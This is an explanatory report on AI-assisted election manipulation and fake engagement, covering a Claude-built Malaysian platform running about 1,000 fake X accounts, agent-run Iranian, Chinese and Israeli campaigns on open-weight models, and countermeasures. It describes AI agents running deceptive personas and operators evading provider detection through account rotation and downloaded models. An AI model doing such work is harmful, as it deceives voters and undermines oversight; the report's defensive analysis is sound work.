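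The Constitutional Court annulled the vote over irregularities that included undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI, so it did not need to settle who the client was. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul an election solely on classified intelligence, because others cannot verify it. That objection applies especially to attribution, where the decisive evidence is often secret.

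The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act on 17 December 2024. It was investigating whether TikTok had done enough about the risk of coordinated or automated accounts exploiting its recommendations, and how the company handled political advertising. The case could reveal records of how far suspicious accounts spread Georgescu's posts. But it concerns TikTok's duties, so a finding against the company would not identify who paid.

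In March 2025 the election authority barred Georgescu from the repeat election, and the Constitutional Court upheld the ban. In September 2025 prosecutors charged him over an alleged plot to cause unrest after the annulment, and described a wider Russian campaign against the election. Neither the ban nor the charge is a court finding about who operated the TikTok accounts.

### The Malaysia platform

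In the case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, the company saw an operator building the system and then looked for the accounts, whereas investigators in Romania saw the accounts first and then looked for the operator.

A customer used Claude to develop and run a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. It made new accounts look established before using them, and a setting controlled how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request to support the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, by giving his account one million artificial views.

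That request shows what someone wanted but not whether it happened. If the platform's own accounts had supplied the views, each account would have had to view the prime minister's posts about 1,000 times, and possibly no additional people would have seen them.

The platform's dashboards also recorded millions of likes and views for a senior government official. Anthropic warns that these figures came from the operator's own tools and that it could not verify them. A company selling influence has a reason to show its clients large numbers. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had spread to real communities.

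The million-view request needed no message, but the platform did much more than inflate counts. It ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which rewrote genuine Malaysian reporting under invented bylines and passed off articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets as independent local news. The operators also produced dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups, and used census and voter data to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty.

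Anthropic reports "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that it says sold access to the service, but it does not describe those links. It published websites, hosting addresses, code repositories and fake accounts connected to the platform, which can help others find the rest of the network. To connect the network to a company, they would also need evidence such as a payment, a registration record or an employee's identity.

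In Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026), the company, BBS Bilisim, says that it neither knew of the activity nor approved it. It said it was checking whether someone, possibly a person previously associated with it, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge, and that it would file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings. This explanation is convenient for the company but possible, because if a former employee had used a company server, the activity would still be traced to the company.

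Less is known about the client. In Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026), the Malaysian politician Azalina Othman Said asks who was behind the operation, who financed it and whose interests it served. The million-view request helps to answer only the last question. By October, according to Mazrul's *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations* (2026), a call for Anwar to address allegations of fake online support had reached parliament. Whether or not those allegations concerned this platform, the beneficiary came under political pressure before anyone had publicly identified who paid.

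The official investigation has made little progress. Morden (2026), in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, reports that on 23 November the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission was still waiting for a reply from Anthropic and had no new information. A member of parliament complained that the deputy communications minister had given the same answer on 11 November. Anthropic writes that the platform's operator had sought a contract with the commission, which is now investigating it. Anthropic found no evidence that the attempt succeeded, but the commission's findings would be more credible if it disclosed its dealings with the operator.

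Other cases in the same report show that investigators often find the operator but cannot confirm a client. Anthropic traced the 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, because the sites shared hosting and were linked to one operator account. The sites' content suggested a customer with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but Anthropic could not confirm one. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news that favoured the Awami League party. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work.

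### Campaigns that run on open models

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run influence campaigns with little human involvement (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). According to the article, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download. Much of the reporting relies on US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly and on unnamed security researchers.

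*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the story, gives more detail. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* summarises the response from IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies. The table separates what named parties have confirmed from what they have not.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The Iranian and Chinese campaigns were state-backed | Unnamed people with knowledge of the campaigns |
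| Agents opened the fake accounts themselves | Unnamed officials and researchers; IntelEye says it bought its accounts |
| Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts | Unnamed people with knowledge of the campaign |
| Agents controlled IntelEye's accounts | An unnamed official and IntelEye's co-founder |
| Iranian and Israeli campaigns used AI | Unnamed officials and Meta |

Readers cannot check how unnamed officials linked the accounts to a government, though the officials may well be right and may have seen evidence that they cannot publish. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) repeats the claim but does not independently confirm it, because it carries a news agency's summary of the Times investigation.

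Meta had described part of this activity in an August report, which called the experiments with AI a "technically significant development" and identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns but gave no details of how they used AI, according to the reprint. The Greek news site Skai.gr reported on 28 August that Meta had exposed an Iranian operation on Facebook and Instagram in which dozens of fake accounts posed as Americans and used AI for political content and memes (*Meta*, 2026). The Times describes an Iranian campaign with the same disguise, so the two may well be the same operation. Meta's account is useful support because the company can see devices and logins. It isn't fully independent, though, since technology companies and US intelligence both investigated the campaigns and may have shared their conclusions.

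The count of 80,000 followers is also an imprecise measure of how many people the accounts reached. Followers can be fake, and real ones may not have seen a particular post. The accounts tagged journalists and politicians in comments, so they may also have reached people who didn't follow them.

IntelEye is the clearest of these cases because the company has admitted running the accounts. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, though only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success. Sellek described this as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

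A US official gave a different version of events, saying that agents had created thousands of accounts and joined discussions of Israel's coming election. Some of their posts supported the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and others opposed him. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with an attempt to stir up argument or to give the accounts a history before a later campaign. In this case the operator is known, but its purpose is disputed and it isn't clear whether it had a client.

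Campaigns like these are harder to investigate when no AI company is involved. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained values and run the model on their own computers. No provider then receives the requests, so none can notice a suspicious plan, refuse part of it, close the account or publish a report. Almost everything known about what the Malaysia platform's operators intended came from requests that Anthropic could see. If they had run a downloaded model themselves, outsiders might have found some fake accounts and a news site, but probably not the request for a million views.

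Investigators can sometimes still find evidence of who runs the accounts. An operator who runs an open model on rented servers leaves records with the hosting company, and platforms still see the accounts' devices and actions. Police can seize computers, and employees can reveal what they know. But these methods are slower, and most begin only after the accounts have become active.

### How common agent-run networks are

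Published cases cannot show how common these networks are. Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse. Investigators are also more likely to find clumsy operators than careful ones.

For *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, the US government contractor Two Six Technologies used machine learning to identify fake or automated accounts on X that promoted Russian or Chinese positions between 2024 and 2026. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, with no major increase over the period, and posting fell by half. The operators tended to reuse old accounts in new campaigns. Two Six concludes that they are not widely using AI agents to create new ones, perhaps because they lack the skill or because X's defences work.

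That finding and the Times report can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The first campaign of a new kind is by definition rare, and Two Six studied only X and did not cover Iran. It also inferred the lack of agents mainly from the number of accounts, which would not change if an agent took over an old account and ran it more convincingly. Two Six did find that accounts posted more slowly, and that more of the pro-Russian ones took long daily breaks that resemble sleep. Either a careful person or an agent could produce these patterns.

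The study's error rates make it better suited to estimating the number of accounts than to accusing individual ones. Its models had an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%. If they flagged 10,000 accounts at those rates, 8,600 flags would be correct, and the true total would be 8,600 / 0.83, or about 10,360. The count would be off by less than 4%, but about one flag in seven would be wrong. Two Six left out accounts made to spread a single narrative and "deep cover" accounts that discuss only another country's politics. The method would also miss accounts that only like posts, because it looks for accounts that share content.

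Most of the accounts Two Six did find attracted very little attention. A typical account received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. An average of 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and received 17 to 22 responses per post, though some of those responses came from other accounts in the network. Two Six does not attribute any of the accounts to a government, since people may support Russia or China without orders from either. Two Six is a contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, and readers have to request its full method. Still, its finding weakens the case that agent-run networks had already become the normal way to promote Russian and Chinese views on X.

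### A graded statement for the Malaysia case

An investigator can avoid overclaiming by grading each claim separately. These grades are one workable scale:

- High: someone with direct access to the records supports the claim, others can check part of it, and nobody with relevant knowledge disputes it.
- Moderate: someone with direct access supports it, but others cannot check the key evidence or the accused party denies it.
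- Low: the claim fits the evidence, but so does at least one other plausible explanation.
- None: there is no public evidence for the claim beyond who benefited.

For the Malaysia platform, the public evidence up to 23 November 2026 supports these grades.

| Claim | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 X accounts were coordinated | High | Anthropic saw the system that managed them and published some of the accounts |
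| Software automated them | High | The system prepared the accounts and set targets for artificial views |
| An AI agent chose what each account did | Low | Claude helped to build and run the network, but a fixed program could have delivered the views |
| One operator ran the accounts | Moderate | One platform managed them, but paying customers may have directed some of the activity |
| BBS Bilisim sold the platform | Moderate | Anthropic reports clear links without explaining them, and the company denies involvement |
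| Anwar or his party paid | None | The requested views would have benefited him, but no public record shows who ordered or paid for them |

The third row is easy to get wrong because an AI model can be involved without choosing which posts to engage with. An operator can use a model to write software that then follows fixed instructions, and a request for a million views requires no judgement about individual posts. In Anthropic's 2025 case, by contrast, Claude decided when a persona should like or share a post.

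The investigator should date each grade and revise it separately from the others. If a bank record showed that a businessman had bought the million views, the investigator could name him as the client for that order with high confidence. It would still be unclear whether Prime Minister Anwar knew, whether BBS Bilisim had sold the service, and whether X had shown Anwar's posts to any more people.

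## Choosing countermeasures and checking that they work

A platform that finds 300 accounts boosting a candidate has options between banning them all and doing nothing. It can make new accounts harder to get, give less weight to likes from the 300 accounts, or rank posts by something other than likes. Governments can penalise the people who buy and sell engagement, and AI companies can stop serving whoever runs the accounts.

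All of these measures burden some honest people, so the response should depend on how strong the evidence is. In the earlier example, 51% of the detector's flags were false alarms, and banning every flagged account would have removed 9,900 innocent users. Ignoring flagged accounts' likes in recommendations would have harmed those users far less, and the platform could easily have reversed it.

| Where it acts | Example | Main cost to honest users | Measure of success |
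|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Phone or identity checks | Exclusion and loss of privacy | Price of a working fake account, and share of real applicants who fail or give up |
| Signals | Less weight for linked likes | Genuine groups lose influence | Extra real views that fake likes still bring |
| Ranking objective | Surveys, or agreement across groups | Minority interests may lose reach | Readers' later ratings, and how far fake signals can still move a post |
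| Market | Penalties for buyers and sellers | Legal costs for ordinary marketers | Price and delivery rate of purchased engagement |
| AI companies | Closing an operator's accounts | Blocked marketing and research | Time from first request to closure, and how often operators return |

### Making accounts more expensive

Many platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message. Sellers get around this with SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards and receive codes on behalf of buyers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

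Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules.

Strict rules in one country may simply send buyers elsewhere. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered, and the researchers found no link between elections and the price of Facebook or Instagram accounts. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, so an operator needs accounts with local numbers. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp accounts and 12% for Telegram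 accounts. When Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications but kept selling verifications for other countries. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and researchers could use the index to check whether it raises prices there.

A working fake account can cost more than the listed price of a verification code because some codes fail. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the provider used virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to block, or physical SIM cards, which look like any customer's. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts, a $0.26 code would cost about $1.24 per working account at a 21% success rate and about $0.29 at 90%.

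How long an account survives matters as much as what it costs. An American account that gives 100 likes before the platform closes it adds about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each like. One closed after five likes adds 5.2 cents per like. A Japanese account that lasts for 100 likes adds 4.9 cents per like. Quick detection can therefore cost an operator as much as a strict check at registration, without requiring documents from honest users. But five likes are seldom enough to identify a fake account reliably, so a platform that acts this quickly will close more innocent accounts.

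### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood goes further than a phone check by requiring the user to show that a unique human being holds the account, for example with an official ID or an eye scan. In some designs the platform learns only that the person is real and has no other account. Proof of personhood would make it much harder for one operator to open 1,000 accounts.

Schroeder and colleagues give three reasons why identity verification is not a complete answer: millions of people have no formal ID, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. People can also sell verified accounts. In *SecuritySnack*, the security firm DomainTools describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts with a category for "real-name" accounts, which implies that they had passed China's national ID check.

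A personhood check limits how many accounts each person can have, but it doesn't show why an account liked a post. Someone paid to click would pass any such check, and so would someone who lets an AI agent use their account. The check may also deter people who need anonymity, such as a civil servant who wants to report corruption, and they may be the least likely to complain publicly. A platform should therefore record which groups fail or abandon the check, as well as how many fake accounts it prevents.

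### What happened to Digg

Digg, a site where users submit links and vote on them, opened a new version to the public in January 2026 and closed it in March. According to 9to5Mac, Digg had planned before the launch to combine "multiple verification cues", and perhaps to make people prove they owned a product before they could join certain communities.

Justin Mezzell, then Digg's chief executive, wrote in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) that bots had left the company unable to trust its votes and comments. He said spammers arrived within hours because Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but these measures were not enough.

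In the same statement, Digg also blamed two ordinary business problems. It had not found a product that enough people wanted, and it had underestimated how attached people were to their existing communities. Reuters reported both the bots and the failure to compete with established platforms. Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* repeats the company's account without independent figures. Digg did not publish what share of votes were fake, how many bans were mistakes, or how many real users it had. The evidence supports the claim that Digg had a serious bot problem, but not that it would have survived with the same audience and no bots.

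Digg's closure is also weak evidence against any particular check, because it is unclear which of the planned checks the site had put in place. A site can also make its links less valuable to spammers by marking them so that search engines give them no credit. Digg does not mention whether it tried this.

Digg returned in May as an AI news site that follows 1,000 people chosen through their connections on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. A fixed list is much harder to flood than an open vote, but people who aren't on it lose their say. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms may have this effect more widely, as platforms and readers fall back on celebrities and large accounts and ordinary users fade from view.

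### Giving suspicious signals less weight

A platform can limit the influence of an account's likes without closing the account. One method is a reputation threshold, which excludes a new account's votes until the account has built up a record. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining such thresholds with network analysis and other checks. Thresholds also delay honest newcomers and give operators a reason to use old accounts, as some already do.

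Another method limits the weight of any group of accounts that regularly act together. For example, a platform could count such a group's likes as the square root of their number, while counting likes from unrelated accounts in full.

| Who liked the post | Counted in full | With the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 200 linked fake accounts | 200 | 14.1 |
| 200 members of a fan club | 200 | 14.1 |
| 50 unrelated readers | 50 | 50 |
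| 200 members of a fan club and 60 unrelated readers | 260 | 74.1 |

The fake accounts drop from well above the 50 unrelated readers to well below them. So does the fan club, although its members are real and like the song. Each fan's like now counts for about 0.07. The rule treats both groups alike because it responds to how closely accounts act together, not who controls them. A song that also attracts 60 outsiders still does well, and attracting outsiders is a reasonable test of whether strangers might enjoy it.

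The effect depends on the rest of the ranking formula. In Reddit's published "hot" formula, cutting 200 net votes to 14.1 lowers a post as much as submitting it about 14.4 hours earlier would. In a system like X's, which predicts what each viewer will do, the platform would have to apply the limit to the model's training data.

The discount also depends on finding the links between accounts. If a platform mistook the 200 fake accounts for 20 separate groups of ten, they would count for 63.2 and beat the unrelated readers again. In the simulated leaderboard attacks, filters likewise stopped crude voting patterns much better than careful ones. To protect fans, a platform could apply the discount only when it recommends a post to people who don't follow the artist.

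Platforms can also wait before counting signals. Twitter's trends list counted tweets that their authors had already deleted. If Twitter had waited half an hour and counted only the tweets that remained, attackers who deleted theirs within minutes would have gained nothing. But news of an earthquake would have reached the list half an hour later. A platform could make exceptions for sudden events that many long-standing, unrelated accounts report.

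Hiding counts acts on readers, not on ranking. Cheng and colleagues propose a "number-free feed" without public like, share or follower totals. The Music Lab experiment and the one-vote experiment by Muchnik and colleagues both suggest this would reduce herding, but neither shows what would happen on a present-day video feed. If a platform hides the counts but still ranks by them, fake likes can still affect where posts appear. Readers also lose a useful guide, and journalists lose one of the few signs of manipulation they can see. Hiding counts for only the first few hours would keep some of their value to both groups.

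A platform can leave part of the decision to readers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest an optional "AI shield" in the browser, which would label posts that show signs of swarm activity and let users hide them or rank them lower. For boosted posts, the label would have to make clear that the suspicion is about the likes, or readers might conclude that a sincere author was a bot.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

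If likes had less influence on ranking, operators would have less reason to buy them. A platform could instead ask readers whether a post was worth their time. Because the platform would choose whom to ask, operators could not choose which posts to rate, as they can with likes.

Suppose 9,000 real people and 1,000 fake accounts see a post. If 5% of the real people and all of the fake accounts like it, 1,000 of its 1,450 likes, or 69%, are fake. If the platform instead surveys 1,000 of the viewers at random and everyone answers, only about 100 of the answers, or 10%, will be fake.

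But people often ignore surveys. If all 100 fake accounts answer but only 5% of the 900 real people do, 100 of the 145 answers are fake, which is 69% again. Random selection therefore protects a survey only if real people answer it or the platform can keep most fake accounts out of the sample. Longer surveys make this worse because they take more of real people's time.

Another approach favours posts that people with different views approve of. X uses a version of it to choose which Community Notes (corrections written by users) to display under posts. A simple rule would score each post by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less. The example below assumes that 100 people in each group rate each post.

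| Post | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| A, after 100 fake approvals in group 1 | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| A, after 100 fake approvals in group 2 | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Adding a hundred supporters from the side that already likes post A has no effect, but adding a hundred who pose as members of the other side, group 2, moves it past post B. An operator would first have to make the accounts behave like group 2 for long enough that the platform placed them there, which takes more work than buying likes. AI agents that maintain consistent personas could reduce that work.

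Even without manipulation, a post that deserves attention may get a low score because it is about a problem that affects only one group and the other group doesn't care. The rule may be better suited to choosing comments on a disputed news story than to ranking a whole feed.

Cheng and colleagues also propose "population-representative feeds", which would show opinions in proportion to how many users hold them. In the earlier example, where half the town supported the bridge, such a feed would show about five comments on each side, even if an operator boosted nine comments against the bridge. An operator who wanted to game this feed would try to change the platform's estimate of what users think, for example by adding fake residents who oppose the bridge. A survey of verified residents would be harder to distort, but it would bring back the problems of identity checks.

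### Acting against buyers and sellers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, banned fake indicators of influence in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The ban covers fake followers, views, plays, likes, shares, reposts and comments, among other signals, according to BCLP's *What the FTC's final rule means for fake indicators* (2024).

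The FTC rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024) prohibits anyone from buying indicators that they knew or should have known were fake and that "materially misrepresent their influence or importance for a commercial purpose". It also prohibits selling such indicators if customers can use them in that way. The FTC says in published answers to questions that advertising and public relations agencies can also be liable.

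The rule took effect on 21 October 2024, and courts can impose penalties of more than $53,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). Enforcement has mostly concerned reviews:

- The first case under the rule included testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025).
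- In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name. Its FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) lists the ban on fake indicators among the rules.
- In April 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements that it claimed would make children taller. The case involved fake reviews and bot-run profiles that posted comments. The final order set a $4 million judgment, of which the company and its two owners have to pay $750,000, according to the FTC.
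- In May 2026 the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service over fake five-star reviews for repair businesses that did not exist, the National Law Review reports.

Of the four actions, the TruHeight case is the closest to AI-run engagement. According to Truth in Advertising's *Ad or Not*, the FTC alleged that the company had bought more than 150 fake profiles that used chatbots such as ChatGPT to write comments on the company's own pages. One founder complained in an email that people were flagging the profiles as bots. None of the four actions, as the FTC and the law firms describe them, was based on purchased likes or followers. *Website and Its Operator Settle FTC Charges They Sold Fake Indicators* (Smith and Gordon, 2019) describes a case of that kind, which the FTC brought against the seller Devumi before the rule existed.

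The European Union's Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms, not on people who buy likes. The largest platforms must assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections and public debate. They must consider how fake accounts or automation could manipulate their service, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against the risks they find, which may include changes to ranking. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

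The Commission's proceedings against TikTok over Romania's election directly concern these duties. In December 2025 the Commission also fined X, partly for selling blue "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts, which the Commission considered deceptive.

The FTC rule probably doesn't apply to an unpaid volunteer who runs 500 automated accounts that like every post by a candidate, because the volunteer buys and sells nothing and has no commercial purpose. Even a paid operator who boosts a stranger's post might argue that the likes misrepresent the stranger's influence, not "their" own. The rule is more likely to apply to a shop that sells likes to political clients, because other customers can use the same likes to promote a business.

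The Digital Services Act would require a large platform to consider the volunteer's accounts when it assessed its risks, whether or not anyone had paid. But the Act sets no penalty for the volunteer, and a small site such as Digg has no equivalent duty. A platform's own terms or another law, such as South Korea's offence of obstructing a business, might still apply.

Platforms can also weaken the market by taking away the reward. In July 2026 X announced that it would remove people from its revenue-sharing programme if they solicited engagement three or more times, for instance by promising to follow everyone who replied (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). X also refers their accounts for suspension. A new creator who doesn't know the rule could lose income over a common habit, so a warning after the first offence would be fairer. The policy does not deter an operator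 whose client pays from outside the platform.

### What AI companies can do

An AI company can refuse to help set up fake accounts, look for requests that fit an influence operation, close the customer's account and pass what it has found to platforms. Anthropic's investigations show that this can expose an operation's plans. But an operator can rotate through many accounts, as the one in Bangladesh did. An operator who runs an open-weight model never has to deal with the company.

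Safety tests that focus on persuasive writing could miss this kind of misuse. Schroeder and colleagues recommend standard tests of a model's persuasiveness before release. An agent that only likes other people's posts may not persuade anyone with its own words, so a useful test would also check whether it agrees to run many accounts in secret for one client. The test must also include legitimate requests, because a charity may ask the same model to find posts worth sharing from its official account.

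It is unclear how far American consumer law will push AI companies to act. In 2024 the FTC settled a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate reviews with details the user had not supplied. One user had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services, though the FTC did not allege that any Rytr review had appeared online. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled the settlement order, finding that there had been no violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The law firm DLA Piper expects few similar reversals, because this was the only AI case the FTC's chairman had voted against. Rytr's tool wrote text, so the decision does not settle what legal duties a company has when its model directs fake likes.

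### Measuring success without counting removals

TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026, or about 960,000 a day, according to Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*. Antipov, writing for a Russian security site, adds that the platform removes fake likes and spam by the billion. These totals measure how much TikTok removed, but not how many real people saw a boosted post before the fake activity was removed.

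The number of fake accounts a platform removes can rise while the problem gets worse. If operators open 100 million fake accounts in one quarter and the platform removes 95 million, 5 million remain. If they open 200 million in the next quarter and the platform removes 180 million, removals have almost doubled, but 20 million of the new accounts remain. Counts of blocked likes are even harder to interpret, because one script that tries the same like 1,000 times may add 1,000 to the total.

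Some accounts also matter much more than others. Antipov describes a network from Kazakhstan in which six profiles had almost 493,000 followers. Removing those six could matter more than removing a million new accounts that nobody follows. Antipov recommends asking how many users a network reached, how quickly TikTok found it and whether its operators came back.

The most direct measure of whether countermeasures work is the exposure that fake signals gain before the platform acts. A platform can estimate this with the randomised test described earlier, ignoring suspicious likes on half of the affected posts. If a platform removes every account in two networks, but one gained 500,000 extra views first and the other gained 300, its countermeasures worked less well against the first.

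Outside auditors can test a platform by buying likes for their own harmless posts without warning the platform, then checking what remains after an hour, a day and a month. The NATO centre's purchases show why auditors should count surviving likes separately from surviving accounts. The platform should also disclose whether and when it discounted the purchased likes in ranking.

Platforms need to measure wrongful removals separately. Suppose a platform removes a million accounts, 50,000 owners appeal and 20,000 get their accounts back. At least 2% of the removals were wrong, but many innocent people never appeal. If staff review 1,000 removals chosen at random and find 60 mistakes, the estimate rises to 6%, or about 60,000 accounts, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The platform should also publish the rate by language and community, since wrongful removals can fall mostly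 on a few groups.

The invented figures below compare two measures that a platform has tried for a month on similar halves of its service.

| Result | Removing more accounts | Discounting linked likes |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts removed | 900,000 | 40,000 |
| Extra real views from fake likes | 30 million | 8 million |
| Purchased test likes that still affect ranking after a day | 60% | 15% |
| Honest accounts removed | 45,000 | 800 |
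| Honest users whose likes lost weight | 0 | 120,000 |

The first measure looks more than 20 times as effective when judged by removals. The second prevents far more of the unwanted exposure and closes far fewer honest accounts, but it reduces the influence of 120,000 real people. They may never find out that their likes count for less, whereas people who lose an account usually notice and can appeal. A platform that chooses the second measure should tell the affected users and give them a way to challenge the decision. It should also repeat the test after a few months, because operators will have had time to adapt.
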